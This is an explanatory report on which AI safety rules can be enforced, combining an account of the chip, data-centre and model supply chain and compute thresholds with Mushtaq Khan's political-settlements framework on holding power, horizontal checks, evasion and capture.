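# Which AI safety rules can be enforced, given who holds power over compute and models

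## What are AI safety rules, and who could enforce them?

AI safety rules are requirements that governments or AI companies themselves place on how AI is made and used, to prevent serious harm such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. On 12 June 2026, the US government sent the AI company Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from two of its leading models, and within hours Anthropic had begun taking both offline for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But US controls dating from October 2022 have not stopped advanced AI chips from reaching China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled there by the end of 2025. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities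 and research institutions were still buying restricted chips up to January 2026.

Both measures came from the US Commerce Department, under export law. The letter went to a single American company, which could comply by closing access on its own systems. The chip controls need compliance from many resellers, shippers and foreign data centres, some of which are beyond the reach of US courts and some of which profit well from breaking the controls. Whether a rule holds therefore depends less on its wording than on who is in a position to refuse, inspect or stop the activity it covers, and on whether they have the power, the ability and a reason to do so.

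### From chip design to user

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Learning those numbers takes so much arithmetic that developers of the most capable models must run tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. Compute is the usual word for the processing power these chips supply.

The chain begins with chip design, where Nvidia leads. At the end of 2025, its chips made up over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The largest cloud companies, which rent out compute from their data centres, also design chips for their own services; *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei. A designer can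 refuse to sell to a buyer, and a government can order it to refuse, but the designer has much less control once a reseller has shipped the chip onward. In principle, the designer could build in a tamper-proof meter that counts the chip's operations. However, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

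Most designers do not make their own chips, and nearly all of them send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply most of the fast memory. Economists measure such concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and ten equal firms score 1,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives leading-edge lithography 10,000 and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, 8,100. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150, both below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated.

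A refusal by TSMC or ASML is thus very hard to work around, which is why the United States and several allies have placed controls on chipmaking machines and components. But after US controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company turned to a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

The finished chips go into a data centre, which the developer may own or rent from a cloud provider. Providers already record, for billing, how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network traffic the job takes. Ansari cites software that identified AI training from signals like these with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has tested it systematically against a customer who is trying to disguise the work. A provider can also demand proof of identity or cut a customer off, but a determined customer can split the job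 among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Where the developer owns the data centre, there is no outside provider to monitor its use, so any inspection would fall to a government.

Training produces the model's weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Outsiders know less about training than about any other stage. A company's managers can halt a training run and its engineers can object to one, but a regulator may not know the run is happening unless the law requires the company to report it.

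A developer that keeps a model's weights on servers it controls and lets users send requests over the internet can withdraw the model later, as Anthropic did in June. If it publishes the weights instead, the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning, a round of further training after the main one, removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls on an outside platform can survive. A government that wants to stop an open-weight model has to act before publication.

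A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps some control after release, because it can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic, for example, required customers of its Fable 5 model to accept 30-day data retention so that it could detect and shut down attempts to get past the safeguards. It acknowledged that the policy hurt it somewhat with customers. Business customers can also put pressure on the developer by declining to buy. None of these controls apply when a user runs downloaded weights on a private machine.

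### Thresholds measured in training operations

A law on advanced AI has to define which models it covers, ideally before they can do damage. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that it would be more direct to regulate models by what they can do. The trouble is that developers often learn this only after training, or even after release. Lawmakers have therefore used the amount of arithmetic in training as a stand-in. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication, and the total for a training run is roughly:

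number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each running at 40 per cent of its peak of 10^15 operations a second, performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second. It would reach a total of 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A developer would need 100,000 such chips to reach 10^26 in the same time. That many chips need a very large building and a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. This is much of the appeal of regulating compute.

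*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The model's provider then has extra duties. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as technology changes. Under *Recital 111*, the total includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, as well as the main training run.

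California, New York and Illinois all set their compute threshold at 10^26 training operations and define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Europe's compute threshold is ten times lower, which affects which models the rules cover. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above Europe's threshold but below the states', and that xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26, which is above both.

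Regulators cannot measure these totals directly. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. Outsiders can only estimate the totals. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, an error that could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

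A more basic difficulty is that training is no longer the only source of capability. A model can also do better by using more compute when it answers, for example by reasoning at length or by trying many answers and keeping the best. The threshold regimes that Ansari reviews in *Beyond Training* attach no duty to the compute used at this stage. For example, a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that computes for longer when it answers. The second model would fall below the American thresholds and the EU one, though the Commission could still designate it individually.

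Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If the projection is roughly right, a rule written for a few very large models will soon cover many, and its enforcers will need either a higher threshold or many more staff.

### The kinds of rule

Most of the rules in force or under discussion for frontier AI belong to one of seven kinds.

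| Kind of rule | What it requires | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | A seller needs a government licence to send advanced chips or chipmaking machines to certain countries | US controls on advanced chips since October 2022 |
| Duties on cloud providers | A provider checks who is renting large amounts of compute, keeps records and reports to government | A US order of 2023 included such duties; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
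| Published safety plans | A developer publishes its plan for managing catastrophic risk and follows it | Laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| Outside audits | An independent auditor checks the developer's compliance every year | Illinois, from January 2028 |
| Government approval before release | A regulator can hold a model back until it is satisfied with the safety evidence | Belfield's proposal for the US and other states; the June 2026 letter blocked access by another legal route |
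| Liability | A developer pays for harm that its model causes | Lawsuits, largely under general law |
| International limits | States cap or ban certain training and let others verify that they comply | Draft agreements by researchers |

The boundaries between types of rules are loose. The June letter applied an export control, a tool built for goods and technical know-how, to AI models, a use that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. Belfield describes how a duty to notify the government of a large training run could grow into a duty to submit a risk assessment, and eventually into a requirement to get permission, as for a rocket launch.

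The international proposals rely heavily on oversight at the top of the supply chain, where chips are made. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that inspectors could monitor chip production because so few firms are involved. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking each chip from the factory to a controlled facility, with a presumption against any transfer outside the system. Both proposals depend on chip production staying concentrated in a few firms, so *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to restrict the spread of chipmaking equipment. China's growing domestic chip industry threatens this plan, as the draft agreement acknowledges.

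AI safety rules also differ in legal force. A company's promise may be more detailed than a statute on the same subject, but an organisation that ignores voluntary guidance faces no penalty (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*).

### Enforced, evaded or captured

A rule is enforced when someone usually detects and punishes violations, or when people obey because they expect that to happen. Speed cameras work mostly in the second way. Drivers who know about the cameras slow down, so few fines may mean the limit is working, and counting penalties is a bad way to judge whether a rule is enforced.

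A rule is evaded when it stays in force but those it covers get round it and nobody stops them. One way to do this is to get restricted goods through a buyer who is allowed to purchase them. US prosecutors allege a similar arrangement involving billions of dollars' worth of AI servers bound for China in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Some ways round a rule are legal. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally let Chinese customers rent chips in data centres abroad, subject to some restrictions on who the customers are and what they do with the chips.

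A rule is captured when the rule or its enforcer comes to serve the people it should restrain. For example, a town might set up a taxi board to protect passengers, but taxi owners win most of the seats and the board devotes itself to refusing licences to newcomers. Capture is harder to recognise than evasion because such a board can look busy and strict, and lobbying alone doesn't prove it. New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement for AI developers, but the requirement was dropped from the law after months of negotiation with what the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes as heavy industry influence. The companies got a weaker rule, but showing capture would take separate evidence that what remains now works in their favour.

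These labels describe what happens to a rule in practice, which can differ greatly from what was passed into law. Illinois's governor signed the state's AI safety act on 6 July 2026. According to Levi and colleagues, the act takes effect in January 2027, the duties to publish a safety plan and undergo an audit begin a year later, and only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce it. For now, the act counts as passed, but nobody can yet say whether developers will obey its main provisions.

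When those provisions do apply, a developer could formally comply by publishing a plan, hiring an auditor and filing every report on time, without changing how it builds or releases a model. The law is effective only if it makes catastrophe less likely. That is much harder to establish than compliance, and comparisons of national AI policy seldom assess it. Prabhakar and colleagues, for example, cover eight jurisdictions but deliberately score only what the policies provide on paper. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that a rule has worked. Full compliance would not show that the law is effective either, because a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would break none of the Illinois act's rules for frontier models.

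## How does power decide whether a rule is enforced?

Two countries can adopt the same law and get opposite results. In the 1980s and 1990s, many economists attributed the wealth of rich countries to institutions such as secure property rights and working courts. *Beyond Institutions* (Kelsall and vom Hau, 2020) notes that this research did less to explain why some countries end up with good institutions and others don't. Since 1995, Mushtaq Khan, an economist at SOAS University of London, has studied the closely related question of why institutions that look alike on paper perform so differently from place to place.

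In *Political Settlements and the Governance of Growth-Enhancing Institutions*, Khan (2010) argues that a rule will probably hold if the organisations strong enough to wreck it can live with what it gives them. Otherwise, they will fight it until they get a better deal or give up. He calls the background to these fights a political settlement, which doesn't have to be a signed agreement. In his later papers, the term means the distribution of power among the organisations that matter for a given rule, when that distribution is stable enough to reproduce itself.

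### Rents and holding power

A rent is the extra income that an organisation gets from a particular rule or institution. Suppose a country lets only one firm import sugar. The firm can charge more than it could if it had competitors, and the extra income is its rent. If the government then opens the trade to everyone, the firm might try to reverse the change by persuading the next government to restore the monopoly. It might get the new law modified so that importers need a warehouse of a size that only it owns. Or it might distort the law in practice by paying customs officers to hold up its rivals' cargo. In *Political Settlements and the Analysis of Institutions*, Khan (2018) expects organisations to support, resist or distort a policy according to their interests and capabilities.

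Whether the sugar firm succeeds depends on its holding power, meaning its ability to outlast others in a contest. Khan takes the idea from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Both drivers would rather swerve than crash, but each wants the other to do it. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where each driver wins, and the winner is whoever can hold out longer. In a political contest, holding out requires the ability to inflict losses on the other side and to absorb the losses it inflicts in return.

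Money helps with both, but it is not the only source of holding power. Khan also stresses the ability to organise, which often has deep historical roots. In some developing countries, for example, a local leader with no official post can be powerful because ministers need the votes the leader can deliver. A shared cause can also keep a group together when it has little money.

### How long each side can hold out

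A simple contest shows how these abilities interact. The formula and numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Khan. Suppose a regulator orders a company to add a safety feature that would cost it $120 million. Fighting the order costs the company $4 million a month in lawyers and lobbying. The regulator thinks the rule is worth up to $60 million of its budget, and spends $3 million a month defending it. Each side gives up when its accumulated costs exceed its stake:

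months a side holds out = stake ÷ cost per month

The company can last 30 months and the regulator only 20, so the company wins. It has spent $80 million to avoid a $120 million cost.

Now suppose the regulator can impose more costs on the company by suspending one of its sales licences during the dispute. This costs the company another $6 million a month, bringing its total to $10 million, and it gives up after 12 months. The regulator wins without spending any more. It could also win by becoming better able to absorb its own costs. If another agency instead lent it lawyers and halved its monthly costs to $1.5 million, it could last 40 months.

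A side can also run out of money before it reaches its limit. If the company had only $40 million to spend, it would have to stop after ten months however much it stood to lose. This is one reason a small company may obey a rule that a large one fights.

The formula assumes that each side fixes a limit in advance. A strictly rational company would instead ignore money already spent and compare only the future costs of fighting with its chance of winning. The formula also ignores what happens when both sides can calculate the outcome. A regulator that expects to lose after 20 months may never issue the order. Open conflict tends to break out when one side has misjudged the other's power, according to *Making anti-corruption real* (Khan and Roy, 2022). A lack of open conflict may therefore mean that the industry obeys its regulator, or that the regulator is afraid to challenge it.

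### Power changes the value of a penalty

Economists usually say that a penalty deters a company if:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the rule

This standard condition isn't Khan's either, but it helps to show where power comes in. Before a company pays a penalty, someone has to detect the violation and the enforcer has to act on it. Detection may also drive away customers, whether or not the enforcer does anything. The expected cost of breaking the rule is then:

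chance of detection × (chance that the enforcer acts × penalty + lost custom)

Suppose skipping a safety test would save a company $50 million, and the legal penalty for skipping it is $200 million. A powerful company can make the enforcer less likely to act, for instance by threatening years of litigation, and can bargain the penalty down to $100 million. The figures in the table are invented, and amounts of money are in millions of dollars.

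| Company | Chance of detection | Chance that the enforcer acts | Penalty | Lost custom | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | 0.4 | 0.9 | 200 | 0 | 72 |
| Powerful company | 0.4 | 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Powerful company facing twice as much inspection | 0.8 | 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Powerful company with customers who leave after a violation | 0.4 | 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 52 |

The small company does the test because skipping it would cost $72 million on average and save only $50 million. The powerful company skips it. Doubling the inspections doesn't change its decision, because the enforcer still seldom acts on what the inspectors find. But when customers are ready to leave, the expected cost of skipping the test rises just above the savings, even though the regulator is no stronger.

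Something like the third row happened in Bangladesh, where about half the doctors and health workers in rural clinics may be absent at any time. The government installed fingerprint monitors and published the absences online. According to Khan and Roy, the monitoring revealed massive absenteeism, but officials took no effective action and could not have done so against so many people.

Khan and Roy use the gap between the first two rows to distinguish two kinds of country. Under a rule of law, every violator who is detected faces the same high chance of punishment. Under rule by law, the state enforces some rules, but how firmly depends on who broke them and who was harmed. For example, an anti-corruption commission might prosecute corrupt opposition politicians and leave the ruling party alone. Its conviction rate could be high while corruption gets worse, because the ruling party has lost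 its main critics.

### Vertical enforcement and horizontal checks

Vertical enforcement comes from a body formally in charge, such as a regulator or a court. A horizontal check is pressure to obey from customers, rivals, suppliers, insurers or others acting in their own interest. They can refuse to deal with a violator, warn others about it or press the regulator to act.

Khan and Roy give the example of a queue, where people usually stop anyone who pushes in and need the police only if that person uses force. This works well in a city bank where the customers have similar standing. In a poor district, people may depend on the local landowner and let him go to the front. A police officer who intervenes may get a reprimand for upsetting someone important. The law and the police are the same in both places, but in the poor district the landowner has more power than the others in the queue.

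Horizontal checks also explain why enforcers do their job. Where many strong organisations depend on a rule, an official who ignores violations will face complaints from them, and one who takes on a powerful violator can count on their support. Without such organisations, the official may find it easier and more profitable to collude with violators. Horizontal relationships can also spread violations, for example when a large firm makes its suppliers join in a fraud.

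Khan and Roy judge whether a rule has enough support by looking for someone with the power, capabilities and interest to enforce it. Power here means holding power, and those checking a violator need about as much of it as the violator has. "Capabilities" refers to how an organisation makes its living. A business that survives by cutting corners has no reason to care whether others follow rules, but a factory that makes complex products does, because it needs reliable suppliers and contracts.

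An organisation that is able to enforce a rule may still have no interest in doing so. A monopoly may be satisfied with its position, and if an industry has only a few powerful firms, they may do better by colluding with the government than by checking one another. Firms have more interest in enforcement when there are many of similar strength, because each wants to stop its competitors from getting special treatment. By this reasoning, the concentration of the AI supply chain gives a government fewer firms to watch, but it also leaves each firm with fewer competitors strong enough to push for enforcement against it.

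Roy, Khan and Slota (2022), in *A New Approach to Anti-Corruption*, turn the approach into a procedure with three mapping steps:

1. Describe the relative power of the organisations involved, starting from their incomes and rents.
2. Describe their productive capabilities, meaning what they add to society, whether economic or otherwise.
3. Work out whether each one would follow or support the rule, given the power and capabilities of the others.

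The researchers then look for anomalies, such as when only one of two similar firms cheats, though both answer to the same agency under the same contract. The agency and the contract can't explain the difference, so something else must, and a horizontal check is a good candidate.

### Evidence from power plants, training schemes and clinics

The largest comparison of this kind in Khan and Roy concerns electricity in Bangladesh. Private plants generate more than 40 per cent of the country's power and sell it to a public distributor. Many investors stayed away because they doubted that the state would honour its contracts. This left the bidding to politically connected firms, which could collude with the officials awarding the contracts. Khan and Roy put the cost of overpriced power contracts at around $1 billion a year.

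The researchers compared 58 private plants over eight years, adjusting for fuel, size and year of construction. They used Mahalanobis distance matching, which pairs each plant with the ones most like it on several measured characteristics. Prices differed by 25 per cent between otherwise similar plants. The cheaper plants came from tenders in which development finance institutions, which support investment in poorer countries, had offered below-market loans that weren't tied to particular investors. Procurement rules that had failed elsewhere worked in these tenders, because the loans reduced the risk for firms without connections and allowed more of them to bid. Connected firms still won some of the contracts, but with much lower bids.

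This is good evidence that competitors can make an existing rule effective, though it has weaknesses. Matching accounts only for measured differences. The adjustments that Khan and Roy list also leave out the loans' direct effect on costs. A firm that borrows cheaply can bid lower even without new competitors, so part of the 25 per cent may come from cheaper borrowing.

A study of job training in Bangladesh avoids this problem by comparing 12 providers that taught the same skills under the same agency and reporting rules. The state paid providers partly according to how many trainees found work, and some invented jobs to collect the money. False claims ranged from none at some providers to 60 per cent at others. The honest providers trained workers for efficient factories, which hired them at once and quickly noticed bad training. Less efficient factories gained little from skilled staff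 and preferred cheap untrained workers. The sample is small, but the law and the regulator are unlikely to explain the difference because they were the same for all 12 providers.

People may also start checking others when a project is designed to benefit them. In a survey of 1,900 households about four flood embankments and cyclone shelters, the less corrupt projects had more people with above-average incomes watching the builders. An embankment attracted more influential monitors if it was also a useful road. The researchers chose the less corrupt projects from more corrupt areas, so honest surroundings could not explain the result.

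In all these cases, some people were already checking others, so the obvious strategy is to strengthen those checks. An agency might offer the same type of loan in more tenders or help more factories become efficient.

Where almost everyone breaks a rule, reformers have to create checks. Khan and Roy suggest finding out who breaks it because they cannot reasonably follow it. In the Bangladeshi clinics, researchers asked doctors to choose between hypothetical packages of working conditions. Some doctors already turned up, some stayed away for reasons such as poor security for women or a lack of amenities for families, and some would not come under any conditions. According to Roy and colleagues, almost half would attend if their conditions changed suitably. The few who still stayed away would then stand out, and their colleagues could put pressure on them. That last step is a prediction, since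 the experiment measured what doctors said they would do.

Sometimes neither strategy is possible. In Nigeria's Niger Delta, people steal crude oil and refine it in small illegal plants, which Roy and colleagues estimate costs about £3 billion a year. Refinery workers, security forces, politicians and the villages that buy the fuel all benefit, so hardly anyone with power wants the trade to stop. Roy and colleagues recommend reducing the harm, for instance by cleaning up water and providing health care, while transforming the local economy with other jobs and solar power. A crackdown would probably fail and might hurt the poorest most.

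These studies all come from the research programme that developed the approach, and all concern corruption and public services in developing countries. They make it plausible that horizontal checks matter elsewhere, but none of them tests this for technology companies.

### Does a settlement need an agreement?

Tim Kelsall, a development researcher at the think tank ODI, disagrees with Khan about what a political settlement is. Kelsall and vom Hau define it as an ongoing agreement among a society's most powerful groups to accept a set of institutions. Each group accepts them because it expects at least a tolerable share of the benefits, and the agreement prevents civil war or general disorder. This definition is closer to the everyday meaning of "settlement", as when the parties to a war or a lawsuit settle.

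Khan (2018), in *Power, Pacts and Political Settlements*, replies that agreements do not enforce themselves, because each party may gain by breaking its word while the others keep theirs. Kelsall treats politics as what game theorists call a cooperative game, in which players can rely on any bargain they strike, but this assumes what needs explaining. Khan sees a settlement as the unplanned result of many organisations pushing against one another. In Khan's view, even the settlement after England's 1688 revolution, which Kelsall cites as a model, did not rest on an agreement to end violence.

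Khan's definition is more useful for AI rules. A dispute over chip exports or safety audits is unlikely to be part of the bargain that keeps a country out of civil war, so it would fall outside the settlement as Kelsall defines it. Khan's objection also applies to voluntary promises by AI companies. Even if they all sign the same pledge, each could gain by being the one that quietly drops it. But Khan's concept is looser, and if any stable pattern of power counts as a settlement, an analyst can find one almost anywhere.

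### The danger of a circular argument

An analyst who infers that a company is powerful because it defeated a rule, and then explains the defeat by the company's power, is making a circular argument. The argument would fit any outcome, because if the rule had survived, the analyst could have said that the regulator was stronger.

The framework is open to this mistake because Roy and colleagues begin their mapping with incomes and rents, and rents are partly the result of past contests over rules. *Studying Political Settlements in Africa* (2017) points out that scholars have used "holding power" to mean different things. It recommends studying several sources of power, including rents, economic structure, ideology and control over violence, and paying attention to political ruptures, when the distribution of power is easier to see. Sarkar (2025), writing about the Horn of Africa, argues that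 changes in who receives rents cannot explain political change on their own, and that the financing of politics explains more.

One remedy is to measure power separately from the results it is meant to explain. For *Political Settlements and Development* (2022), Kelsall, Schulz and colleagues surveyed 129 country experts about who held power in different periods, then compared the answers with economic growth and other outcomes. The project covered 42 countries, according to the Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester. This is an improvement, but an expert who knows that a country grew quickly may remember its government as stronger than it was.

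For a dispute over a single rule, an analyst can look at facts that were available before the dispute began, such as each side's cash, whether customers could switch to another supplier, and whether the government itself relies on the company's products. The analyst should also say beforehand who is likely to win. Khan accepts that a judgement about when power has shifted is at first a matter of opinion, which observers have to check against evidence over time.

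### Would it work in rich countries?

Khan developed his framework mainly for developing countries, where much power comes from informal networks such as those between politicians and their followers. In rich countries, he argues, power comes largely from incomes that formal rules and rights already protect. Powerful organisations there have less reason to undermine the law in general, and the state can enforce it. Anthropic's swift compliance with the June letter shows that formal authority can be strong in the United States.

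Khan's account implies that when a new rule in the US or the EU threatens a large company's rents, the company will more often try to change the rule than break it openly. Amendments, exemptions, delays and court rulings adapt the formal rule to suit those who hold power, so counting only violations would miss most of the resistance to it. New York's dropped audit requirement fits this pattern, though a single case can't establish it.

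A rule that has survived the legislature and the courts may still be enforced selectively, which Khan and Roy acknowledge happens in every country. They attribute the rule of law to dense networks of similarly powerful organisations that check one another, so a country can have a strong rule of law in general but few effective checks in an industry as concentrated as frontier AI. Where chips pass through countries with weaker enforcement, Khan's original account of evasion and collusion may apply with little change.

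### Questions to ask of an AI rule

There appears to be no published study that applies Khan's framework to frontier AI. The following questions adapt it, and add some safeguards against circular reasoning:

1. Who would lose income if the rule held, and roughly how much? A company that would lose very little has no reason to start an expensive fight.
2. How long could each side hold out? The evidence should come from before the contest, and should cover what each side can do to the other as well as what it can afford.
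3. Can the enforcer detect a violation, and does it act when it finds one? A past penalty against a company of similar size is better evidence than a high maximum fine.
4. Does anyone else lose from violations and have the means to make the violator pay? A customer who cares about safety but has no other supplier is a weak check.
5. Can the companies covered by the rule actually follow it? If many cannot, the deliberate violators will be hard to pick out.
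6. Would the enforcer treat a company with friends in government like any other?
7. Is it cheaper for a company to get round the rule or to have it rewritten? If getting round it is cheaper, evasion is the main danger. If rewriting it is cheaper, the danger is capture.
8. What would show that the prediction was wrong? For a rule expected to fail, this might be a large company that gives up a profitable product because of it.

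## Who holds power over chips, data centres and models?

A company's size is only a rough guide to its holding power in a dispute over an AI rule. Nvidia is one of the world's most profitable companies, but it relies on TSMC to make its chips and on the US government for permission to sell the best ones to China.

### Nvidia and its largest customers

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and made a net profit of $65.3 billion. 财联社, a Chinese financial news service, reports in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) that Nvidia has about 90 per cent of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share lower, at just over 66 per cent, because it counts all the computing power in use, including cloud companies' own chips.

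Nvidia's most important customers are the hyperscalers, meaning the handful of companies with the largest data centres. They accounted for $60.1 billion of the quarter's sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which summarises Nvidia's filing. That is just over half of its revenue, so a joint boycott looks like a serious threat. But suppose they all stopped buying, and Nvidia kept the same profit margin on its other sales:

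- remaining revenue: 115.8 − 60.1 = $55.7 billion
- gross profit, at Nvidia's margin of 74.8 per cent: $41.7 billion
- operating profit, after $9.2 billion of operating expenses: $32.5 billion

In a boycott, Nvidia would still make more than $30 billion a quarter, but that figure leaves out its commitments to suppliers, which had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. The products it sold in the quarter cost it about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of spending at that rate. Nvidia could survive for some time, but it would need to find other buyers quickly or renegotiate with its suppliers.

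The hyperscalers have some alternatives to Nvidia. Google's own chips, called TPUs, supply most of its computing power, and both Google and Amazon have begun selling their chips to others. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for chips from makers other than Nvidia. But 财联社 reports that Google, Amazon and similar companies still spend most of their chip budgets with Nvidia. AMD, Nvidia's nearest traditional rival, had data-centre revenue of $6.7 billion in the latest quarter it had reported by August, against Nvidia's $107.6 billion in the quarter to October.

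Export controls have also cost Nvidia less than one might expect. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that the company was preparing to export its H200 chip to China. In November, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors in China. A company growing this fast can afford both to obey the controls and to lobby against them for years.

### TSMC, ASML and the memory makers

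TSMC's share of the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs, reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover all chips, including simple ones for cars and household goods, so they understate TSMC's lead in the advanced chips that AI needs.

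*台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) reports that TSMC took in about $40.2 billion that quarter, and that AI chips helped keep its advanced production lines full. With a full order book, TSMC loses little by refusing one customer, because another will take its place. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain see TSMC becoming more open about its bargaining power. TSMC expected revenue in the fourth quarter to rise another 15 per cent.

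TSMC can't use the same strength against governments, because it can't quickly move its main plants out of Taiwan and it uses American technology that the US government can restrict. This helps explain why it stopped supplying Huawei when US rules required it. TSMC would be very effective at enforcing a rule that a government imposed on chip designers. But it has little reason to do so voluntarily, since a rule that reduced total demand for AI chips would leave it with idle factories.

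ASML needs a Dutch export licence for its extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. A halt in sales would work slowly, because chipmakers could keep running the machines they own, at least until they needed spare parts or servicing. It would first affect the construction of new plants. Restricting sales is therefore a good way to limit how many chips a country can make in five years' time, but it would do little to stop a dangerous training run next month.

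Competition among the three leading memory makers does little to help buyers when all three are short of stock. A general memory shortage in 2026 has pushed up prices and brought extra orders to foundries such as SMIC, according to 蘇. While the shortage lasts, memory makers can choose their customers. Like TSMC, they would lose from any rule that cut demand for AI hardware.

### The owners of data centres

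Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Epoch AI described capital spending on AI as approaching $1 trillion a year, so the totals have probably grown a great deal since.

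These figures estimate who controls the chips, but the legal position can be more complicated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors jointly own some of the data centres it assigns to technology companies, and that others serve as collateral for loans. The estimates also combine chips that companies rent out with those they use for their own products. Meta, for example, has no cloud business and uses much of its computing power to choose which advertisements and posts to show users.

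A cloud provider has a lot of power over a developer that rents from it. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving its users, so losing a provider would interrupt its products as well as its research. A replacement would probably be hard to find, because hyperscalers are already building data centres faster than chip supply is growing, according to 财联社. Few of them are likely to have hundreds of thousands of idle chips.

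How much a provider would suffer from losing an AI developer as a customer depends on what else it can do with the chips. Google could give them to its own AI researchers or use them in its search engine. Oracle has no leading AI developer of its own and mainly rents out its AI chips. It would need a new customer, so OpenAI has more bargaining power with Oracle than Anthropic has with Google.

### Developers and the compute they use

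Most frontier developers rent their chips or share them with a parent company. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Each figure is the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Use in December 2025 | 90 per cent interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
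| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Its own data centres |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have led. OpenAI's data centres drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. The company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

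Together, the five developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. If Google's five million were a quarter of the world total, the total was about 20 million, and the five used less than a third of it. A rule that covered only frontier training would therefore leave most AI chips unregulated. That should make it easier to pass than a rule on all large data centres, because fewer businesses would have reason to oppose it. But someone could still train a dangerous model by bringing together enough of the unregulated chips.

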